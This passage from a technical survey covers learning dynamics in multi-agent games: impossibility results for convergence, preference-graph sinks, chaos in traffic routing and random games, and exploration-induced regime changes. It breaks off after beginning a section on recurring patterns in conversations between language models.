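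One of the proofs is short and uses a game by James Jordan in which three agents each play heads or tails. Agent 1 earns 1 for differing from agent 2 and 0 for matching. The same rule applies to agent 2 with agent 3, and to agent 3 with agent 1. At the only equilibrium, each agent plays heads half the time.

If agent 3's payoff for playing heads against tails rises from 1 to 1.1, agent 3 is indifferent between its actions only when agent 1 plays heads with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. In the new equilibrium, agent 1 therefore plays heads with that probability, and the other two still play heads with probability one half. A convergent rule must leave agent 1's strategy unchanged there. Since agent 1's payoffs are the same in both games, an uncoupled rule must also leave its strategy unchanged at 0.52 in the original game when the others are at one half. The same holds for any probability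 near one half. Agent 1's strategy therefore has no effect on its own rate of change, so its diagonal entry in the Jacobian is zero. By symmetry, all three diagonal entries are zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so they can't all have negative real parts.

Under the replicator equation, for instance, the eigenvalues at this equilibrium are $-0.5$ and $0.25 \pm 0.43i$. They add up to zero, and almost every nearby trajectory spirals away.

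The theorem leaves several possibilities open. Uncoupled rules can converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Some rules stay near an equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it. Others converge to *correlated equilibria*, in which the agents' actions may depend on each other, as when drivers obey a traffic light, and no agent gains by deviating. Hart and Mas-Colell also did not settle what rules with a richer memory of the past could do. Randomness also helps, since one of the randomised rules in Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, almost certainly converges to approximate equilibria, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*.

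### Chain recurrence

Agents that knew everyone's payoffs could get round the uncoupled theorem by computing an equilibrium and moving straight to it. Milionis and colleagues asked whether any rule, uncoupled or not, could have exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run behaviour in every game. They used the mathematician Charles Conley's definition of long-run behaviour, which covers everything a system might do.

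Suppose we follow the system from a state $x$ for at least one unit of time, jump by at most a distance $\varepsilon$, and repeat. The jumps are like rounding errors chosen by an adversary. If, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite sequence of this kind leads back to $x$, then $x$ is *chain recurrent*.

A fixed point is chain recurrent without any jumps, and so is a state on a cycle, since the system returns to it exactly after enough laps. Under Poincaré recurrence, the system returns to within $\varepsilon$ of its starting state, and one jump closes the gap. Conley proved that every trajectory approaches the chain recurrent set, and that some Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory outside it.

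In the version of matching pennies where both players win if the coins agree, the chain recurrent set consists of the four corners and the centre. The potential rises everywhere else, and small enough jumps cannot cancel that rise. In ordinary matching pennies, every state is chain recurrent. Jumps also lead from one loop to the next, so the whole square forms a single component. A program that takes discrete steps spirals outward along a chain of this kind.

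### A game that defeats every deterministic rule

Milionis and colleagues found a game for which no learning rule has a chain recurrent set equal to the set of Nash equilibria. They assume only that the strategies at any later time depend continuously on the present ones, without randomness or memory of earlier play.

The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors for two agents. Its equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments in a four-dimensional strategy space. If every trajectory converged to this loop in the required sense, the flow would eventually carry the whole space into a thin tube around it. But the space is solid and the tube has a hole through the middle, so no continuous motion can turn one into the other, just as nobody can pull a drum skin onto its rim without tearing it. Some starting points must therefore never reach the loop.

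The result still holds for approximate equilibria, where agents may be up to about 0.09 short of their best payoff (with payoffs between 0 and 1). It then applies to a range of games instead of a single special one.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the exact theorem relies on a strict definition of convergence and on a *degenerate* game, one with numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. In a nondegenerate game, agents can pick an equilibrium and move towards it in a straight line. But computing the direction of the first step is as hard as finding an equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this in general.

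Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that converges in all games faces the same obstacle, but the conjecture was still open in February 2026. They did prove a version directly relevant to assurance. If such a rule had easily computed steps and an easily computed Lyapunov function, then PPAD and CLS, two classes of problems widely believed to differ, would be the same. Engineers are therefore very unlikely to find a learning rule with a certificate of convergence that works for every game, and will have to use the structure of their particular game.

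### Drawing the preference graph

Chain recurrent sets can be hopelessly complicated to compute, but a game's payoffs provide a finite substitute. The *preference graph* has a node for every *pure profile*, meaning a choice of one definite action by each agent. An arrow joins two profiles if they differ in one agent's action, and it points to the one that agent prefers. (If the agent is indifferent, there are arrows both ways.)

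Jordan's ring has eight profiles. In HHH, every agent matches its neighbour and would gain by switching. In THH, only agent 2 matches the agent it watches, so the only arrow leads to TTH. The full list is:

| Profile | Agents that gain by switching | Next profile |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1, 2 or 3 | THH, HTH or HHT |
| TTT | 1, 2 or 3 | HTT, THT or TTH |
| THH | 2 | TTH |
| TTH | 1 | HTH |
| HTH | 3 | HTT |
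| HTT | 2 | HHT |
| HHT | 1 | THT |
| THT | 3 | THH |

The last six rows form a cycle that no arrow leaves. This is a *sink component*, or sink, a set of profiles in which every profile leads to every other and no arrow leads out. HHH and TTT lie outside it. In the game where two players win by matching, HH and TT are separate sinks with one profile each. In ordinary matching pennies, all four profiles form a single sink.

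### How sinks relate to attractors

Learning agents usually mix their actions, so we need to translate a sink into a region of mixed strategies. Its *content* is the set of all mixed strategies that give positive probability only to profiles in the sink. In Jordan's ring, the mixed strategies form a cube, and the content is the six edges that connect the six profiles.

Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink of the graph, so the number of attractors is finite. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved this in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*. The conjecture fails because each step in the graph changes one agent's strategy, while learning agents all change theirs at the same time.

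Part of their counterexample has three agents choosing 0 or 1. Each prefers 1 if the other two agree and 0 if they disagree. At 000 everyone wants to switch, but once one agent has switched, the others want to stay where they are, so no path leads from 000 to 111. If all three play 1 with the same probability $w$, however, the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w(1-w)(2w-1)^2,$$

which is never negative. From just above 0, $w$ climbs towards one half, and an arbitrarily small nudge there sends it on to 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou built this block into a larger game with two sinks, one containing 000 and the other 111. The game has only one attractor.

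For two-player games, they also found a condition, *pseudoconvexity*, that guarantees a sink's content is an attractor. Zero-sum and potential games both satisfy this condition. A program can check it quickly by comparing payoff differences in two-by-two blocks of the payoff table.

The graph is also reliable for simple cycles, with any number of agents. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) proves that if a sink is a single cycle, its content is an attractor of the replicator dynamics whatever the payoff sizes. For other cycles, the paper gives a test that multiplies one matrix per arrow and examines the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the product. A cycle that passes is stable under both the replicator dynamics and best-response dynamics, in which agents move towards their best reply.

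In Jordan's ring, play on this attractor pauses near each corner of the cube it reaches. An agent's preference starts to reverse only when the neighbour it watches switches, and the reversal takes as long as the preference took to build up. With equal payoffs, this makes each pause about as long as the previous two combined, so each pause lasts about 1.62 times as long as the one before, and each lap takes about 18 times as long as the last. If a test ended during one of the later pauses, play would appear to have converged.

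The averages do not settle either, unlike those in matching pennies. Each stop takes up about 38 per cent of the time elapsed by its end, so it always pulls the average towards its own corner. In a real program, noise or a minimum probability for each action would limit the length of the stops.

### The odds of each sink

If a game has several sinks, it helps to know how likely each one is. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, turn the graph into a Markov chain that follows each arrow with probability proportional to the payoff gain. The chance $h_i$ of ending in a given sink from profile $i$ then satisfies

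$$h_i = \sum_j p_{ij} h_j ,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from $i$ to $j$, and $h$ is 1 in the sink itself and 0 in the others.

In the stag hunt from the previous section, if one agent hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter would gain 2 by switching and the hare hunter 1. They therefore end up both hunting hare with probability 2/3 and both hunting stag with probability 1/3.

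*α-Rank*, which Czarnecki, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) introduced to rank game-playing agents, uses a similar chain with some chance of moves that lower payoffs. It imagines a population of $m$ copies in each agent's place, one of which tries a new strategy. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) gives the probability that the new strategy takes over as

$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha \Delta f}}{1 - e^{-\alpha m \Delta f}},$$

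where $\Delta f$ is the gain in payoff and $\alpha$ sets how strongly payoffs matter. For $m = 10$ and $\alpha\Delta f = 1$, the new strategy takes over 63 per cent of the time. If it is worse by the same amount, it does so about once in 13,000 attempts. For large $\alpha$ the chain almost always follows the arrows, and its stationary distribution, which provides the ranking, concentrates on the sinks. As *OpenSpiel* (2019) notes, the method can rank agents that beat each other in a circle, which Elo ratings cannot.

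α-Rank's ranking does not predict how much time learning agents will spend in each profile. In Jordan's ring, α-Rank with a large $\alpha$ gives each of the six profiles a share of about one sixth, but under the replicator dynamics the fraction of time spent in each profile does not converge.

Both methods need much more computation as games grow. The α-Rank matrix has a row and a column for every joint strategy, as *α^α-Rank* (2019) points out, so a game with ten agents and ten strategies each needs ten billion rows. Hakim and colleagues can find the sinks in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table, but the table grows just as fast. They ran their algorithm on random games with two to twelve agents and two to twelve strategies each. For mixed starting strategies, they used repeated simulation on a laptop and got results accurate to about 1 per cent.

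A game can be described compactly when each agent's payoff depends on only a few neighbours, but finding the game's sinks is still PSPACE-complete, a level of difficulty for which nobody expects a fast general algorithm.

### Using a sink as evidence

Suppose the three agents in Jordan's ring are backup jobs that choose between two servers, and the hazard is all three using the same server. The hazardous outcomes, HHH and TTT, are outside the sink as long as each job prefers to differ from its neighbour. An engineer who knows the order of the payoffs but not their sizes can therefore conclude that the probability of the hazard falls towards zero once play is near the cycle.

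The conclusion does not cover what happens before the jobs reach their long-run behaviour, or how long that takes. Keeping them out of the hazardous states from the beginning would need a trapping region, which a later section covers. There is also an exception. Three identical jobs that start with identical probabilities stay identical under the replicator equation and converge to the equilibrium, where all three use the same server a quarter of the time. An operator who deploys exact copies therefore gives the jobs the worst starting point, although any small difference between them eventually moves them away from that equilibrium.

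The prediction can also fail if agents use a different learning rule. Agents that computed the equilibrium and moved straight to it would end up at the centre of the cube, far from the sink. The proof that attractors contain sinks also works for many variants of the replicator dynamics, but *What preferences can* (2026) describes the long-run behaviour of learning as poorly understood outside special classes such as zero-sum and potential games.

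In many games the sink is too large to be useful. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) shows that if every profile leads to every other, as in rock-paper-scissors, then every mixed strategy is chain recurrent, so the prediction rules out nothing. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), this happens in all zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, which are the games in which learning cycles most reliably. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) gives a three-by-three example where the prediction is slightly more informative, because the sink contains only eight of the nine profiles.

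An attractor can also be larger than the region where play ends up. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game with two actions for one agent and three for the other, in which one of the three actions is always worse than another. The replicator dynamics eliminate that action from every interior starting point, yet the only attractor is the whole strategy space. An assurance case based on the attractor would have to allow for an action that the agent abandons.

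### Payoffs in a cycle

Agents can earn more when learning fails to reach equilibrium. The three agents in the previous section that did so were playing Jordan's ring with unequal payoffs, where an agent that differs from its neighbour gets 1 or $p$, depending on which of them chooses which action. Ligett and Piliouras (2011) describe a result they obtained with Robert Kleinberg and Éva Tardos that the advantage of the cycle has no upper limit. As $p$ grows, the equilibrium total stays below 3, while the total on the cycle is $p+1$, the highest that any strategy profile gives.

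This result is good for the group but not necessarily for each agent. During each stop on the cycle, one agent earns nothing, and the stops keep getting longer.

Czechowski and Piliouras give conditions under which learning does at least as well on average as a Nash equilibrium, for games in which each agent's payoff depends on only one other agent. There is no such guarantee in general. In *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied drivers who choose between two identical roads, where the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. An even split is both the equilibrium and the best possible outcome. But if there are enough drivers for a given learning rate, they overreact together and nearly all swap roads each day. As the number of drivers grows, the average delay approaches twice the optimum, the worst value possible. Averaged over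 time, each road still carries exactly half the traffic, so an operator who checked only that average would conclude the drivers had reached equilibrium.

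## Chaos and sudden changes of regime in learning agents

Drivers who learn to choose between two identical roads may end up swapping roads together every day, as the previous section described. They never reach equilibrium, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict which road they will take tomorrow. If one road is better than the other, the same drivers' behaviour can become chaotic. Adding more drivers is enough to cause this, even if the drivers themselves don't change.

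### Traffic on two unequal roads

Suppose $N$ units of traffic choose between two roads every day, and a share $x$ takes road 1. The delay is $0.3Nx$ on road 1 and $0.7N(1-x)$ on road 2, so the delays are equal when $x = 0.7$. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and also the split with the least total delay. All drivers start with the same probabilities and use multiplicative weights with step size $\eta$, treating delay as a negative payoff. Chotibut and colleagues reduce the whole system to a map with one variable,

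$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{x_t + (1-x_t)\,e^{a(x_t-b)}}, \qquad a = \eta N,$$

where $b$ is the equilibrium share, here 0.7. The rule is easier to read in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = \ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} - a(x_t - b).$$

Every day, the log-odds of choosing road 1 fall by $a$ times the excess traffic on it, so $a$ measures how strongly the drivers as a group react to congestion. It is the product of the learning rate and the total demand, so doubling the total demand has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

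Near equilibrium, a small excess $d$ on road 1 raises the log-odds by $d/(b(1-b))$, and the update subtracts $ad$. The next day's excess is therefore $\big(1 - ab(1-b)\big)d$, which matches the slope that Chotibut and colleagues get by differentiating the map. The equilibrium is stable when this slope is above $-1$, which means $a < 2/(b(1-b))$, or about 9.52 for $b = 0.7$. At $a = 9$ the slope is $-0.89$, so the traffic overshoots every day and recovers slowly. At $a = 10$ it is $-1.1$, and each small overshoot is larger than the one before.

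Iterating the map for $b = 0.7$ gives these long-run patterns:

| $a$ | Share of traffic on road 1 | Average total delay above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | settles at 0.70 | 0% |
| 11 | repeats 0.90, 0.50 | 19% |
| 13.4 | repeats 0.92, 0.38, 0.98, 0.52 | 31% |
| 16 | chaotic, between 0.25 and 0.998 | about 31% |
| 18 | repeats 0.18, 0.9996, 0.92 | 65% |

The two-day cycle is stable until $a$ reaches about 12.9, where a four-day cycle replaces it. Cycles of 8, 16 and more days follow over shorter and shorter ranges of $a$, and chaos begins at about 14.1. This sequence is called *period doubling*. The simulations by Chotibut and colleagues for the same $b$ also go from a fixed point to cycles of two and four days and then to chaos. At $a = 16$ the Lyapunov exponent is about a third, so a small error in the measured traffic doubles roughly every two days.

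With a step size of 0.01, 800 units of traffic give $a = 8$, and the split settles at 70/30. If demand grows to 1,600 units, $a$ rises to 16 and the traffic becomes chaotic, even with the same software. This is a potential game, so the drivers would always settle under the replicator equation. That guarantee fails here because the program updates in discrete steps, and more traffic makes the same step size effectively larger. Reducing the learning rate over time does not necessarily help, since Chotibut and colleagues show that a slowly growing population can keep the system chaotic forever.

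Chotibut and colleagues prove that whenever the two roads differ, a large enough $a$ gives the map a cycle of period three. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, the map then also has cycles of every other period, and an uncountable set of starting points whose trajectories keep coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. This is a standard definition of chaos, and the map meets it at $a = 18$, the last row of the table. Yet almost every starting point there ends up in the same three-day cycle, because the irregular trajectories are so rare that a random starting point would practically never lead to one. A proof of chaos in this sense therefore does not show that a typical run will look chaotic, and the Lyapunov exponent of typical runs is the better guide.

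If the roads are identical, chaos never appears. The daily swapping begins at $a = 8$ and continues for every larger value.

Two of the four promises from the first section still hold in the chaotic case. At $a = 16$, road 1's share eventually stays between 0.25 and 0.998, and its long-run average is exactly 0.7, as it is for every $a$. But the average delay is above its optimal value, because total delay rises with the variance of the traffic. The ratio of the average delay to its optimal value is $1 + \text{Var}(x)/(b(1-b))$.

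Chaos can persist even when drivers differ. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies populations with mixed learning rates and starting habits. If everyone learns slowly enough, the population settles, though which equilibrium it reaches depends on how it started. If everyone learns fast enough and the roads differ, its behaviour is chaotic. In one simulation with 999 types of driver, whose values of $a$ ranged from 6 to 42, each type was still behaving erratically after 20,000 rounds. The time average over the whole population still converges to the equilibrium split, but the time average for a single type may not.

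Learning rules other than multiplicative weights can also produce chaos. In *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) studied two-action potential games in which agents earn more by choosing differently from the agents they meet, and switch actions after comparing payoffs. The dynamics of these games are well behaved in continuous time, but some natural rules for imitating more successful agents make them chaotic in discrete time.

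### Chaos in continuous time

Chaos can also arise without large steps. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found it in the replicator equation, where the steps are infinitely small. They used rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss, but gave one player $\varepsilon$ and the other $-\varepsilon$ for a tie. The game is still zero-sum, and the only equilibrium is still for both players to play each action a third of the time.

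Each player has two independent probabilities, which gives the system four variables. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which rules out chaos for two variables, therefore does not apply. In the ordinary game with $\varepsilon = 0$, Sato and colleagues found only regular motion, with all four Lyapunov exponents at zero. They then raised $\varepsilon$ and followed trajectories from the same five starting points, which differed only in how the first player divided its play between paper and scissors:

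| Start | Largest exponent, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Largest exponent, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4 | about 0 | 0.012 |
| 5 | about 0 | about 0 |

Neighbouring starting points in this table differ by one percentage point. A regular trajectory lies arbitrarily close to every chaotic one, and nobody can tell which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce. A test from one starting point therefore gives little information about its neighbours.

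An exponent of 0.049 means that errors double about every 14 units of time, while one lap of the cycle close to equilibrium takes about 11. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023), which revisits this game, uses the *Lyapunov time* to measure how far ahead one can predict. This is the inverse of the largest exponent, here about 20 units.

The conserved quantity from the section on cycling still keeps each trajectory away from the edges, and average payoffs still equal those at equilibrium. But payoffs vary more over time than they would at equilibrium, so a risk-averse agent would prefer the equilibrium.

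Sato and colleagues also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners either reach a Nash equilibrium or become chaotic. They reason that an agent that can extrapolate a regular pattern in its opponent's learning will exploit it, so the pattern should not last. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it with agents that forecast each other.

The zero-sum version of this chaos turns out to be fragile. Suppose that agents gradually forget old payoffs. The replicator equation then gains a second term,

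$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big[(v_i - \bar v) - T\Big(\ln x_i - \sum_j x_j \ln x_j\Big)\Big],$$

which pushes every agent towards playing all actions equally. Its strength $T$ is the ratio of memory loss to sensitivity to payoffs. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, prove that if every linked pair of agents plays a zero-sum game, any positive $T$ makes the agents converge to a single point. In the game above, deviations close to equilibrium shrink like $e^{-Tt}$, so with $T = 0.01$ they halve about every 70 units of time.

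According to *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020), play in ordinary rock-paper-scissors is regular with two players but chaotic with three who are all linked to each other. Each link is still a zero-sum game, so a little forgetting would remove this chaos too.

Forgetting does not help as reliably when the game is not zero-sum. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) gave both players a memory-loss rate of 0.01 and set one player's reward for a tie at 0.5. Play approached a limit cycle when the other player's reward for a tie was 0.025, and a chaotic attractor when it was $-0.365$. The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive, which indicates chaos, over a considerable part of the range of tie rewards they tried, so a small change to one player's reward can switch the system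 between order and chaos.

Random mistakes have similarly mixed effects. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that mistakes can suppress chaos and lead players to equilibrium, but that the equations with mistakes also have limit cycles and chaotic trajectories.

### How common chaos is in random games

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) looked for typical behaviour by generating two-player games at random, with 50 actions per player. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and kept them fixed while the players learned. A parameter $\Gamma$ sets the correlation between the two players' payoffs. The game is zero-sum when $\Gamma = -1$, and the payoffs are unrelated when $\Gamma = 0$ and identical when $\Gamma = 1$.

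Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for each action $i$. At each step the player multiplies the old score by $1-\alpha$ and adds the payoff the action would have earned on average. The player then chooses action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$. Players forget past payoffs faster when $\alpha$ is larger, and respond more strongly to differences between the scores when $\beta$ is larger. For small steps this gives the equation above with $T = \alpha/\beta$.

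Play usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. With unrelated payoffs and long memories, it usually ended in a limit cycle or chaos. The chaotic attractors often had many dimensions, especially at a $\Gamma$ of about $-0.6$, and Galla and Farmer could not explain why. In one run, the probability of an action fell as low as $10^{-72}$ between bursts of heavy use. Total payoffs also alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large swings, much like prices in financial markets. A monitoring team that watched only a quiet period would have had no warning of the next burst.

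Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled at a fixed point. A finite test can therefore wrongly suggest that a system will stay steady or that it will stay chaotic.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to $p$ players. Simulation is difficult at this scale, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has $10^{11}$ payoffs. They used methods from the physics of disordered materials to calculate the stability boundary for games with very many actions. When payoffs are uncorrelated, all starts lead to one stable point only if

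$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)} .$$

The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. As $p$ grows, the boundary for negatively correlated payoffs approaches the same value, so the unstable region eventually covers any given value of $\alpha/\beta$. When payoffs are positively correlated and memories are long, players instead reach one of many fixed points, and the starting point determines which.

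Simulations with two to five players broadly confirmed the boundary. The formula matched the simulations well for two players with 50 actions each. For five players, who were limited to four actions each, the simulated boundary was at a smaller $\alpha/\beta$ than the formula predicts.

The result depends on how one measures sensitivity to payoffs. When many opponents each spread their play over $N$ actions, their choices average out and an agent's own actions all earn nearly the same. Sanders and colleagues compensate by making agents more sensitive as players join, so $\beta$ in the formula is the raw sensitivity divided by $N^{(p-1)/2}$. If the raw sensitivity stayed fixed, the threshold for raw $\alpha/\beta$ would fall instead, from about 0.52 for two players to 0.03 for five when each has ten actions. But such agents would settle because they hardly responded to payoffs. The theorem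 is therefore best read as a warning about agents sensitive enough to act on the payoff differences they face.

The random-game results work better as a prior for a system nobody has analysed than as a forecast for one whose payoffs are known. Galla and Farmer defend applying them to real tasks by arguing that any payoff table is a possible draw from their distribution, so one can estimate its $\Gamma$ and look up the likely behaviour. This defence is rather weak, because real payoffs have a structure that independent random draws almost never produce. For example, delay depends only on how many drivers use a road, and most agents affect only a few others. Structure can make a system safer, as in zero-sum games with forgetting, but the two-road game is highly structured and still becomes chaotic.

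Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, avoided the objection by studying every type of game with two players and two actions each. They found that play fails to converge when the best responses form a cycle, as in matching pennies, and the players adapt quickly. Play can then follow a limit cycle or become chaotic. When the best responses do not form a cycle, quick learners go straight to an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. An engineer can check for such a cycle without assuming anything about how the payoffs arose.

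### How exploration creates and destroys equilibria

The ratio $T$ has another name in machine learning. In *Q-learning*, an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and usually, but not always, picks the best one. A common version plays action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$, where $T$ is the *exploration rate*. In a game with no changing environment, its smooth approximation is the equation with the forgetting term. The fixed points are *quantal response equilibria*, in which each agent plays

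$$x_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}} .$$

As $T$ approaches zero these points approach Nash equilibria, and at very large $T$ every agent plays at random.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) proves that in potential games these agents always converge to a set of such equilibria. As they learn, the potential plus $T$ times each agent's *entropy*, a measure of how random its play is, rises. Chaos is therefore impossible in the smooth equation, but sudden changes of regime can still occur.

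The stag hunt from an earlier section shows how they happen. Hunting stag pays 4 with a partner and 1 alone, while hare always pays 3. If both agents hunt stag with probability $p$, stag pays $1 + 3p$ on average, so equilibrium requires

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{3p-2}{T} .$$

For small $T$ this has three solutions: a stable one near $p = 1$, a stable one near 0, and an unstable one between them. As $T$ rises, the upper two move towards each other, and at $T \approx 0.32$ they meet at $p \approx 0.88$ and vanish in a *saddle-node bifurcation*. Agents that hunt stag about 88 per cent of the time when $T$ is just below this value will do so only about 0.2 per cent of the time when it is just above.

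Lowering $T$ again restores the stag equilibrium, but the agents are already in the basin of the hare equilibrium and stay there. If a developer raises exploration for a while and then switches it off, every setting returns to its old value, but each agent now earns 3 instead of 4. Which equilibrium the agents are in depends on the history of $T$ as well as the present settings.

The same manoeuvre can also help. If hare yields 1.5 instead of 3, the hare equilibrium is the one that vanishes, at a $T$ of about 0.12. Agents stuck at hare then move to stag and stay there after exploration stops, so each gets 4 instead of 1.5. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, for any factor $M$, there are potential games in which a period of exploration multiplies every agent's long-run payoff by at least $M$, and others in which exploration divides that payoff by at least $M$.

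They also describe the shape of the surface that the equilibria form as the two agents' exploration rates vary. Which jumps are possible depends on whether this surface is connected. In small games, a developer could calculate the surface before changing the exploration schedule.

### Convergence in networks

With enough exploration, only one equilibrium remains, and the agents converge to it from any starting point. Earlier results suggested that the amount of exploration needed grows with the number of agents, which would make this approach useless for large groups. Hussain and colleagues show that the amount depends on which agents affect which others.

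They consider agents linked in a network, where each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate games with its neighbours. Let $\delta_k$ be the most that agent $k$'s reward for any action can change when one neighbour switches action, and let $n_k$ be its number of neighbours. If every agent's exploration rate satisfies

$$T_k > \delta_k\, n_k ,$$

the group has one quantal response equilibrium and always converges to it. The total number of agents does not appear.

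Suppose agents play the original stag hunt with each neighbour. When one neighbour switches action, the reward for hunting stag changes by 3, so $\delta_k = 3$. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so the condition requires an exploration rate above 6, however large the ring is. If 100 agents are all linked to each other, each needs a rate above 297. In a star, only the central agent, which is linked to all the others, needs a high rate. The others each have one neighbour and need a rate above 3.

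A second condition replaces $\delta_k$ with a measure of how far the agents' interests coincide. Let $A$ and $B$ be the payoff matrices of two linked agents, and let $\sigma$ be the largest norm of $A + B^{\top}$ over all links, so $\sigma$ is zero if every linked pair plays a zero-sum game. It is enough for every agent's rate to exceed $\tfrac12\sigma$ times the largest number of neighbours any agent has. If every linked pair plays the same game, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix can replace the number of neighbours. For a star with 100 outer agents, this reduces the multiplier of $\tfrac12\sigma$ from 100 to 10.

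These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they can be much stricter than needed. For a single pair playing the stag hunt, the first condition requires $T > 3$, but the calculation above shows that only one equilibrium remains once $T$ exceeds 0.32.

This caution lowers the agents' payoffs. At $T = 3$ they hunt stag about 44 per cent of the time and earn about 2.7 each, less than at either Nash equilibrium of the original game. Each could gain 0.3 by always hunting hare. Hussain and colleagues give a formula for this gap and a procedure that lowers exploration rates step by step to reduce it while keeping play stable. The procedure needs a central coordinator, so it suits a company running its own agents better than a market of competitors.

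All of this holds for the smooth equation, and large steps can undo it, as they do on the two roads.

### Noise and newer algorithms

The equations in this section leave out chance by assuming that each agent plays so many rounds between updates that it learns the exact average payoff of every action. Real agents update after a few noisy rewards. Noise could hide a chaotic pattern or keep play moving around an equilibrium that would otherwise be stable.

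Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make complicated behaviour more common, but report that it made little difference in the earlier two-player work. Pangallo and colleagues also found that their classification held when they added randomness.

Two experiments with people give evidence that noisy learners can keep changing their play instead of settling, though neither shows chaos. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles in groups of people who played repeatedly against random opponents. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, groups of twelve people played 100 rounds. They strayed further from equal shares of rock, paper and scissors when a win paid only slightly more than a tie, which evolutionary models predict but Nash equilibrium does not.

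Galla and Farmer note that parameters fitted to human play in other experiments give an $\alpha/\beta$ of about 0.03, which would often fall in or near the chaotic region. Those experiments used games with few actions, so the comparison with 50-action games is speculative.

A harder objection is that few developers now deploy agents that keep one score per action. Modern agents are usually neural networks that respond to a changing environment, and they may remember past rounds or model their opponents. This objection weakens the convergence theorems more than the examples of chaos. Leonardos and Piliouras note that many problems with exploration already appear in games without a changing environment. A more general algorithm that covers these games as special cases can't be guaranteed to converge if it fails to converge in them. But a proof that simple Q-learners converge does not extend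 to neural networks.

Some of the mechanism may still carry over to neural networks, which developers often train with an added reward for entropy. The exploration term in Q-learning is mathematically the same kind of reward. Developers therefore have some reason to expect that a larger entropy reward will make a group of agents more stable, but they cannot calculate from the theorems how large it has to be.

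## Stable patterns in conversations between language models

The agents in the last three sections changed their strategies as they learned. In a conversation between language models, usually only the text changes, yet long conversations often drift towards the same few themes or phrases regardless of how they began. Many researchers call these patterns attractors. They are easy to reproduce, but it is less clear that they are attractors in the mathematical sense.

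### Loops that run on text

In the simplest loop, a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes the update rule as

$$a_{t+1} = F(a_t) = \text{LLM}(P(a_t)),$$

where $a_t$ is the current text and $P$ places it inside a fixed prompt, such as a request to rewrite it. The model receives nothing else, so the text is the whole state. Most models choose their words partly at random, in which case $F$ gives the odds of each possible next text.

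A conversation has a larger state, because each model receives the whole transcript, with labels showing who wrote what. The transcript grows every turn, so while all of it fits in the prompt, the latest message can repeat but the full state can't, even if both models keep sending the same word. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) treats dialogue as a separate family of update rules from loops that replace the old text or append to it, because how new text enters the prompt may affect where the loop ends up.

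Researchers cannot plot a transcript directly, so they simplify it. They use an *embedding* model to turn each message into a list of several hundred numbers, which places messages with similar meanings close together, or they use a classifier or another language model to give each message a label or a score. Both methods discard most of the state. Two messages with nearly the same embedding can lead to different replies, so a conversation that returns to the same point on the plot may not have returned to the same state.

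### From the telephone game to paraphrase cycles

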